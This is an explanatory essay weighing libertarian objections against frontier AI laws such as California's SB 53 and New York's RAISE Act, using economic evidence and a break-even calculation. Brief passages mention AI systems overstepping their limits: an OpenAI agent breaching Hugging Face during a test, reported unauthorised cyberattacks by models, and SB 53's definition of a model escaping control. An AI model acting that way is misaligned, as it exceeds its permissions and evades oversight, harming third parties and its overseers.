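# Can regulating frontier AI do more harm than good? The libertarian objections and the case for a limited first law

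## What frontier AI regulation is and what it is compared with

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, in force or proposed, that put duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws address catastrophic risk, the risk that a single event causes mass casualties or very large economic damage, such as a biological attack that a model helped someone prepare or a cyberattack that a model ran unsupervised. Most AI law has other targets. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by American state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision software.

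Libertarians and many economists object that frontier AI laws will slow useful progress, shelter the large firms they cover and give the state a power it will misuse. Supporters answer that the public cannot rely on developers' promises, and that a narrow law, mostly about disclosure, is a safe way to begin. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have each passed rules of some kind. *United States*, a note by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, surveys them. As of early December 2026, Congress has bills before it but has not passed a statute.

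### Whom the laws cover

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but a statute needs a measurable definition. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), starts with the "foundation model", which has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

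A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year, and only large developers have the heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the New York law does not cover a hospital or start-up that builds a product on someone else's model.

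*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper, offered 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold and gave reasons for basing rules on the amount of computation used in training. The number is simple and objective, and a developer knows before training starts whether the rules will apply. More computing power tends to produce broader capabilities, and because it is expensive, a company that can afford that much can probably afford compliance too. The main drawback, which the paper also named, is that algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year and a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover. SB 53 addresses this by having California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

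The revenue test is meant to spare small firms the paperwork, but it lets a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell train a model above the computing threshold and escape most of the duties. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. New York first covered companies that spent over $5 million in computing on one model and over $100 million in total, then replaced this with the revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, sets thresholds of $100 million in training cost and $500 million in annual revenue from the system itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers neither structured tests nor unreleased systems, although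 the incident that prompted it, a breach of the software platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

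### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Voluntary commitments are at the light end of the range. They are public promises about safety that developers make and no law enforces. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes one such commitment, the September 2026 accord between President Trump and six technology chief executives.

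A disclosure law requires developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents, but sets no safety standard of its own. Under California's SB 53, for example, each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer writes its own framework, but it must follow it and may not make misleading statements about doing so.

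The next measure is the independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer does what it claims or meets a standard. Illinois will require one every year from 2028.

Licensing forbids developing or releasing a model without prior government approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for the release of advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A licence can also apply to the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to require every AI firm valued at $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress before doing business.

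Heaviest is the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent one on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

An objection to one form of regulation may not apply to another. The risk that an official will delay an application for a year is a serious objection to a licence, but not to a duty to publish a document. Much of the public argument ignores this difference, with critics attacking licensing to defeat disclosure and supporters defending disclosure to build support for licensing.

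Liability is the main alternative to ex ante regulation. Ex ante regulation sets duties that a company must meet before any harm occurs, while liability is a duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm afterward. The two overlap in practice because the prospect of paying damages also makes a company careful in advance, as LawAI's primer observes. Ex ante rules are most useful where harm is irreversible or happens too fast to remedy, but they require someone to predict the harm, and they may cover more than they should. Liability lets a society learn from what actually goes wrong, but only after people have been harmed. Developers pay the costs of complying with ex ante rules first and usually pass them on to customers, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss until a court fully compensates them, which may never happen.

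### More harm than what?

"More harm than good" is a comparison, and it has no answer until someone specifies what would happen without the rule. The account can be written in one line:

*net benefit = (harm expected under the baseline − harm expected under the rule) − (added compliance cost + benefits delayed + competition lost + added misuse of state power)*

Each cost and benefit of a law is measured as a difference from the baseline. The benefit depends heavily on the size of the disaster the law might prevent. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. That saves an expected $10 million a year, which modest compliance costs across the industry could cancel out. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the same cut is worth $10 billion a year. People who agree on all of a law's costs can therefore still disagree about the law, because they disagree about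 how likely or severe the worst accidents would be.

There are at least three baselines in play.

One baseline is no new law, which leaves existing statutes, the courts and competition to limit harm as far as they can. Libertarian critics usually compare regulation with this baseline. Every burden a rule imposes and every harm it prevents then count in full.

*The developers' own promises.* According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all report consistently. A law that requires the same practice therefore adds little cost, but it also adds little safety unless some developer would otherwise have broken or dropped its promise. On this baseline, the case for a disclosure law depends almost wholly on how likely developers are to keep their promises without one.

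Officials who have no statute may improvise. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, calls this "de facto licensing". OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 model only in a limited preview, at the government's request. The Center says officials cleared a broad launch in July. Five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

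If the state is already deciding which models reach the public, a statute with written criteria might reduce the room for abuse rather than increase it. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A libertarian could fairly reply that a statute would make permanent a practice that the next president could otherwise drop.

The actual situation in December 2026 combines all three with state laws. This makes any federal bill harder to assess, because a federal law that displaced stricter state rules could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

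### The camps

Libertarians who oppose nearly all AI rules distrust the state more than they distrust the developers. They argue that existing law already punishes people who cause harm, that careless firms lose business to competitors, and that an agency with power over models will sooner or later use it for purposes nobody voted for. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, reject the market-only view but accept that a frontier company has strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin its reputation and prompt regulators to act against it. Their objection concerns externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. A company weighs the harm a disaster would do to itself, but a large enough disaster would do far more harm to everyone else.

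Classical liberals share the suspicion of government but hold that preventing grave harm to third parties is part of its proper job, so they can accept a law confined to catastrophic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, is close to this position. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Winter and Bullock reach a similar position by a different argument. They want governments to *prepare* to regulate, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection and competent institutions. Much depends on whether the burden on AI companies would be "negligible", as they expect.

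Advocates of binding standards think that publication is too weak, because a developer can disclose a poor safety policy and carry on. They want someone to have the authority to test models and stop the dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of the institute told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, which, if true, is a reason not to wait.

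Advocates of a pause would go further and halt frontier development. A group named Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. The campaign can cite a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, although people can think that without wanting all development stopped.

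### The 2023 blueprint and its authors' concessions

*Frontier AI Regulation* already contained much of this argument. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. The paper describes three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread. About three months after ChatGPT appeared, for example, Stanford researchers tried to recreate it for less than $600, though later work suggested that such copies fall short of the original.

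Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards, requirements to register and report so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to secure compliance, ranging from self-certification to fines and licences. Under the standards, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, decide whether and how to release the model based on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it afterwards. SB 53 broadly enacts the reporting part but not the rest. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and lighter tools looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

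Their list of possible unintended effects resembles a summary of the libertarian case. Any burden placed on developers slows innovation, other things being equal, and a poorly designed rule might even hinder safety research. Licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. Narrow political interests or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to constrain AI. Regulators who depend on industry for expertise risk regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it covers. Companies might move abroad, early rules might become hard to change, and officials might keep widening the definition of danger.

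The authors replied that these harms need weighing against the harms of unfettered development, and that rules aimed at a few upstream models could make it easier for small companies to build on them with confidence. They held this view "tentatively" and did not estimate the size of the effects. Both sides therefore agreed early on that the harms exist, but still disagreed about how large they are and whether careful design can contain them.

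One premise has changed since 2023, when the authors wrote that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By December 2026 the Associated Press was reporting that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Those incidents fall well short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, but they make it harder to call the whole subject speculative.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

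- **2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish their white paper.
- **2023:** A bipartisan Senate framework, in a document from Sen. Blumenthal's office, proposes licensing by an independent oversight body.
- **2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.
- **29 September 2025:** Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53.
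- **19 December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act with amendments still to come, according to Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **June 2026:** The Trump administration applies export controls to Fable and Mythos.
- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal oversight bill.
- **September 2026:** Six chief executives sign the voluntary accord with President Trump.
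- **November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **3 December 2026:** Senator Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act.
- **By 4 December 2026:** The White House's SI Force gives frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

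## What compliance and delay cost

Economists were making the case against safety rules long before anyone trained a frontier model. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. Rules impose costs: the staff and paperwork of compliance, and sometimes a wait before a product can go on sale.
2. Companies facing those costs develop less, or release it later.
3. The lost benefits are large, and nobody sees them, because a product that never appeared has no disappointed customers.
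4. The loss can therefore exceed the harm that the rules prevent.

Few people dispute that rules cause some loss, and the conclusion is only that this loss *can* be larger than the harm prevented. Whether it is larger for a particular law depends on how much development the law holds back, what that development would have been worth, and how much harm the law prevents. The four steps don't measure the harm prevented.

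The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the cost of strangling AI "incalculable" and contrasts speculative fears with tangible benefits. Some of AI's benefits are tangible, such as the $500 million that Microsoft reports saving in its call centres in one year, but others are forecasts. Cautious forecasters expect AI to add 1% to 2% to American GDP over the next decade, while optimists expect 8% or even 15%. A 15% gain is about as speculative as the feared disasters.

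The forecasts allow at least a rough calculation. In an economy of about $30 trillion, an extra 1% of output is worth $300 billion a year, or $25 billion a month. An extra 15% is worth $375 billion a month. A rule that held back all of AI for a month would therefore cost between $25 billion and $375 billion, far more than any plausible bill for lawyers and paperwork. A pause on development might have a similar effect. Delaying a single model costs much less, because its would-be users lose only its advantage over the best model already on sale.

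### Entrants who never arrive

Products that were never released are hard to count, but economists can measure the fall in new releases. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) measures it for phone apps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and applies to any developer with users in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

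The economists queried Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019 and collected data on 4.1 million apps, using installations and user ratings to gauge how much people used each one. At the end of 2017, 2.8 million apps were available, and within a year that number fell by almost a third. Entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. In a separate survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

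How much users lose when fewer apps are released depends on whether developers can tell in advance which ones will succeed. If they can, higher costs eliminate the unsuccessful apps and users hardly notice. If they can't, cutting entry by half also removes half of the eventual successes. Janßen and colleagues found something close to the second situation. The number of apps reaching 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%, in both cases nearly as much as entry.

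They then estimated the loss in consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay. Removing 47.2% of apps at random from a model of the market reduced the surplus from $45 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter, or by 32%. The loss fell to 17.5% when they allowed for the slight foresight developers seem to have had. Both figures describe a distant long run in which every surviving app entered under the new law. They say they have little confidence in the price estimate behind the dollar amounts.

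The working paper estimates the annual loss at $28.74 per user. Using values from other research, it puts the gain from less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. It still does not judge the GDPR on these results alone, and it had not been peer-reviewed.

Privacy researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had mistaken Google's removal of outdated apps for developers leaving because of the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, then removed those whose developers had not updated them. It had not done this on such a scale in ten years. One sharp drop in the number of apps came more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its total in the quarters after the law, much as it had in the quarters before.

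This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of existing apps, but it does less to undermine the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply, and their estimate of consumer losses rests on entry alone. Apple's store is not a clean comparison either, though, because the GDPR applied there too. Entry also started falling on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but a maturing market would produce much the same pattern. The GDPR probably deterred some new apps, but the evidence does not establish that it deterred half of them.

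Little of this transfers directly to a law covering a handful of very large developers. The losses came from raising costs for many small entrants, while the heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. The GDPR also reduced revenue by restricting targeted advertising, whereas a disclosure law doesn't restrict what a developer can sell. The point about unpredictability does apply, because if a rule deterred even one new frontier laboratory, nobody could assume that laboratory would have been a poor one. This is a stronger argument against licensing every developer than against a disclosure law that exempts newcomers.

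### Firms that stop growing

Rules that take effect at a certain company size can also hold back existing companies. In France, a firm with 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and meet other obligations that a firm with 49 doesn't have. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study how the obligations affect innovation, measured by patents.

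The economists began by comparing French firms of different sizes and found that the share of innovating firms dips sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of that size may differ from others in many ways, so the economists also examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. A bigger market normally encourages a firm to innovate, but firms just below the threshold responded far less than others.

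A modest burden can have this effect because it applies to the firm's whole business once the firm crosses the threshold. Suppose a firm has 20 products, each earning a profit of 1, and a 21st would push it over the threshold, where a 2.6% levy applies to all its profit. Total profit would rise from 20 to about 20.45. The new product would add less than half of what it would add for a firm well away from the threshold, so the firm has less than half the incentive to invent it.

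By the study's estimate, the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits. In a model of the whole economy, a tax of that size lowers innovation by 5.7% and annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The resulting welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption, about double the estimates of earlier studies that treated technology as fixed. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, the three economists' summary for VoxEU, concludes that the usual estimates of regulatory cost are too low because they ignore innovation. This is good evidence that some of the cost goes unseen.

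The fall shows up only in incremental patents. A firm that is going to cross the threshold prefers to cross it by a wide margin, so the rules do not discourage ambitious projects. This result needs some caution, because other researchers cited in the paper found the reverse across countries, with employment protection reducing radical innovation but not incremental innovation. The study also measures only the costs of the rules. In another summary, Aghion and colleagues warn against concluding that the rules are all bad, since society may value job security enough to justify them.

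Frontier AI laws have thresholds too, and a company with $490 million in revenue would have some reason to hesitate before growing past $500 million, but there are unlikely to be many such companies. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had annualised revenue of $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* That is 130 times the threshold, and no developer of that size will shrink to avoid publishing a safety framework. The threshold for computing power may affect behaviour more, because a laboratory can choose to stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations. Society might lose a better model as a result. Or the laboratory might find a more efficient route to the same capabilities, and then the economic loss would be small but the law would not cover the model.

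### Products that wait for approval

Drug regulation is the critics' classic example. Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a limited time to reject it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year also required companies to prove that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over clinical testing.

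Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

*new drugs this year = a + b × prescriptions sold + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already developed*

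The equation uses its two measures of demand from about two years earlier, because development took roughly that long. For the years after 1962, it predicts about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire gap to the amendments. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs that would have worked against the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

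The weak point is that Peltzman attributes the whole gap to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that his equation contains only demand, so the gap also includes the effects of any supply-side changes after 1962. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, may have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted it even without the law, to protect themselves.

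Grabowski and colleagues reject an explanation more favorable to the FDA, that the missing drugs were mostly worthless. Expert ratings that Peltzman collected suggest that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law.

To separate the law's effect from other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Britain's own drug discoveries also declined during the 1960s while its companies spent more on research, so the American law is unlikely to explain the whole American decline. Some of the British decline may have resulted from the American law, however, because British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind. Britain also introduced its own safety reviews in 1963. The researchers counted the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation, knowing that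 this would understate the law's effect. They found no statistically significant break in British research productivity when the 1963 reviews began, in sharp contrast to the United States after 1962. Peltzman's claim that the law caused all of the American decline looks too strong, but a substantial effect is likely.

Counting new drugs also misses some of what the law achieved. Greene and Podolsky (2012) credit it with laying the groundwork for the phased clinical trials that have since produced most American knowledge about which treatments work. Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study. By contrast, Hooper and Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, blame the law for six decades of lost lives and judge that it did more damage than thalidomide.

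For frontier AI, the drug case is good evidence about licensing, which the MONITOR Act proposes, but poor evidence about disclosure, which doesn't require developers to wait for approval. Kahn quotes David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, as predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks is objecting to any regulatory agency for AI, but his objection applies only to an agency that can withhold approval. Given the 1962 law, one thing to check in a licensing bill is whether approval becomes automatic if the regulator misses a deadline.

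A patient may have no substitute for a drug held up in an approval queue, whereas a business waiting for one AI model can usually use another. But developers replace their models within months, so a delay that a drug company would survive could use up most of a model's commercial life.

### Estimates made for AI

The largest AI-specific figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* estimates that preempting state AI laws, or displacing them with federal law, would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper government purchasing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade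 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the other $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue, on the assumption that businesses adopt AI faster once the state laws are gone.

The $561 billion is therefore an estimate of federal revenue, not of compliance costs or savings to developers. It depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, which a rough check suggests are generous. If the federal government collects about 17 cents of each additional dollar of national income, $561 billion in revenue requires around $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade, or roughly 1% of GDP. Cautious forecasters expect a gain of about that size from AI altogether, while CCIA in effect attributes it to the removal of state laws.

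The estimate also varies considerably between calculations. In another one, Wagener, the CCIA economist who produced the $600 billion figure, estimated a benefit of up to $269 billion over a decade, made up of $65 billion in purchasing and up to $204 billion in taxes. In this version, the tax component is less than half as large and the purchasing component is two-thirds larger. Both versions cover state AI regulation in general, and only a few of the state laws concern frontier developers. Even if the full $600 billion were correct, there would be no way to tell how much of it to attribute to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

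The same difficulty affects an estimate cited by Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Common Sense Institute projected that Colorado's SB 205 would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. That law addresses discrimination by automated systems and applies to ordinary businesses across the economy, so the projection doesn't show what a law for the largest developers would do.

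Suppose, for illustration, that a disclosure law led five developers to spend $40 million each a year on compliance, enough for a hundred well-paid specialists and their overheads. The total would be $200 million a year. For a company with Anthropic's reported revenue, $40 million is about 0.06% of sales. For one that has just passed $500 million in revenue, it is 8%, a significant expense, so a fixed cost favours large firms. The added cost would be lower for a developer that already publishes a safety framework voluntarily.

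### Industries that grew under safety rules

Supporters of regulation reply that other industries have thrived under strict safety rules. Kahn makes this argument about cars and restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, he notes, though they must satisfy food safety inspectors and labour law. He concedes that big chains may find compliance easier, but says the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. Aviation and medicines are further examples. Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and air travel became a mass industry under that system.

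These examples refute the strongest version of the objection, that safety rules kill a technology, but they do not show that the rules did little harm. American drug companies increased their research spending severalfold after 1962, so by that measure the industry was flourishing. Over the same period, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and one estimate cited by Grabowski and colleagues is that the cost of developing each one rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million in a decade. An industry can grow under regulation and still produce fewer new things than it otherwise would have, so the relevant comparison is with the same industry under different rules rather than with its own past.

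The reply is more persuasive when it explains how rules might help an industry grow. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad may buy more once somebody independent has checked them. Peltzman accepted that the 1962 law might in principle have increased the flow of new drugs by making doctors trust them, but he estimated that it had reduced it. The effect is more plausible in aviation, where one airline's crash can frighten passengers of other airlines too.

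The type of regulation also differs. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the government checks afterwards, while aircraft and drugs need approval in advance. All of these rules are stricter than a disclosure law, so if anything the industries' growth makes it harder to argue that disclosure alone would cripple AI. That growth is a much weaker defence of licensing, because the measured losses come from the drug industry, where approval is slow.

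A separate reply is that a serious AI accident may bring harsher rules than any now proposed. The drug law is the best example. The bill grew out of Senate hearings on overpriced and ineffective drugs, and Peltzman doubted that Congress would have passed it without thalidomide. The resulting law was poorly suited to preventing such an accident. Hooper and Henderson, in the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, cite drug researchers who think that even the 1962 requirements would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. If critics are right that the amendments did lasting damage, they have their own reason to support light rules that make a serious AI accident less likely.

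The thalidomide story complicates this appealing argument, because it suggests that a sensible first law may offer little protection against an overreaction to a disaster somewhere else. The United States already had a safety rule, and the FDA had used it to keep the drug off the market. Most of the deformed babies were born in Europe. Congress acted anyway, partly because companies had given the drug to American doctors for loosely supervised trials.

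### An illustrative break-even calculation

The pieces fit into one inequality. A rule passes if

*p × L × r > C + D*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the rule, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of the risk that the rule removes, *C* is the yearly cost of compliance, and *D* is the value of the benefits lost to delay.

The following numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing. Let compliance cost $0.2 billion a year and delay cost $1 billion, for a total of $1.2 billion. Let the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss be 1%, which makes the expected loss $10 billion a year. If the rule cuts that chance by a fifth, it saves $2 billion and passes. If it cuts the chance by a tenth, it saves $1 billion and fails. It breaks even at 12%. Changing one input at a time gives:

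| Change from the starting case | Expected yearly loss without the rule | Cost of the rule | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| Compliance costs twice as much | $10 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| The rule causes no delay | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Delay costs $5 billion | $10 billion | $5.2 billion | 52% |
| The yearly chance is 5% | $50 billion | $1.2 billion | 2.4% |
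| The yearly chance is 0.1% | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 120%, so no rule could pass |

Compliance spending, the easiest cost to measure, hardly matters here. The camps are really divided over the other inputs.

Critics who call catastrophe speculative are arguing that *p* is low, and at 0.1% the rule would cost more than it saves even if it worked perfectly. Advocates of binding standards think *p* is higher and rising as models become more capable. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

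The form of the rule matters most for delay. A duty to publish a document should put *D* close to zero, so a very small reduction in risk would be enough to justify it. A licence with a long queue could push *D* into the billions. On the cautious forecast that AI will add 1% to American output, AI as a whole contributes $1 billion in a little over a day. On the 15% forecast, it does so in about two hours. People also disagree about whether a delayed benefit is a lost one. If $1 billion in savings arrives a year late, the cost at 5% interest is $50 million, and the rule that cuts the risk by a tenth now passes comfortably. But if the benefit was a treatment for someone who died in the meantime, all of it is lost.

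That leaves *r*, the share of the risk that the rule removes. The Cato Institute thinks it is negligible, because AI capabilities will advance whatever Western governments do and anyone can download capable open models. Supporters expect a rule that makes developers follow their own safety plans to remove more of the risk. The studies of apps, French firms and drugs cannot settle this, because they were designed to measure lost innovation, which belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality.

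Reducing the chance of harsher rules after an accident counts as a benefit. Suppose a catastrophe would also provoke a bad law whose total cost, over its lifetime, is *X*. The rule that cuts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe by a tenth makes that law less likely by 0.1 percentage points a year, which is worth *X* divided by 1,000 a year. Without this benefit, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits by $0.2 billion a year, so it would break even if the bad law cost $200 billion.

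## Making rules before the risks are understood

The break-even calculation depends on the probability of catastrophe and how much a rule would reduce it, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. This uncertainty leads critics of early regulation to favor waiting and supporters to favor starting. Both have a point, because either a catastrophe or a bad law may be permanent.

### The knowledge problem

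Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners fail because they lack the knowledge they need. Millions of people each hold a fragment of it, such as which ship is sailing half-empty or which machine is idle. Much of it changes from day to day, and nobody writes it down. Prices let people respond to what others know without anyone having to collect that knowledge in one place.

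Hayek was attacking economic planning, not safety rules, and he accepted limits on working hours and on the use of poisons. Critics of AI regulation extend his argument to risk, saying that a regulator can't know in advance which dangers will matter. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* makes this case, without naming Hayek, against the licensing agency that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress in 2023. A model's abilities are hard to know before somebody builds it, and ChatGPT surprised even its makers. Detailed rules would soon be out of date. A vague standard would last longer, but it would let officials stop almost any research, which would discourage investors. The article concludes that rules against a distant threat should wait until regulators know more about it.

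Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in AEI's *Regulating AI*, contrasts AI with medicines. A new drug might harm only the people who take it, and testing gives a fair idea of which doses are safe. Regulators taking precautions with AI have to presume that somebody already knows which harms to look for.

Lawmakers have sometimes guessed wrong about technology, which supports the critics. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

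But prices can't guide decisions about catastrophic risk the way they guide the use of shipping space, because they leave out harm to third parties. The relevant knowledge is also less scattered than in the economy Hayek described. A handful of developers hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, so a regulator could ask them for it.

According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic theory paper, the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report what they really believe. Regulators' limited knowledge is therefore a good argument against prescribing a particular safeguard in advance, but a poor one against making developers reveal what they have found, since regulators don't learn anything just by waiting.

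### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The strict form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might endanger public health or safety until the person proposing it proves it safe. The EU uses a milder version, close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which officials weigh the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating.

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer advocates permissionless innovation for AI, an approach that reverses the burden of proof. Under this approach, people may build and sell a new technology without asking anyone first, while the government enforces existing laws and encourages "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

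The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. Societies usually learn to handle a technology by trial and error, and that method fails if the first serious error kills millions of people. Some scholars argue that if the possible loss is infinite, as human extinction arguably would be, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits may also be infinite, since a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both are infinite, we can't determine which is greater by multiplying each by its probability.

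Law & Liberty calls the precautionary principle self-refuting because blocking an innovation creates risks of its own. It leaves society with less wealth to spend on protection, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would also have to forbid the rule that blocks the innovation. Officials also have a reason to refuse too often, since the public will blame them for a harmful product they allowed but not for a useful one they blocked. The self-refutation argument defeats the strict form of the principle but not the EU's form, which already counts the costs of regulating.

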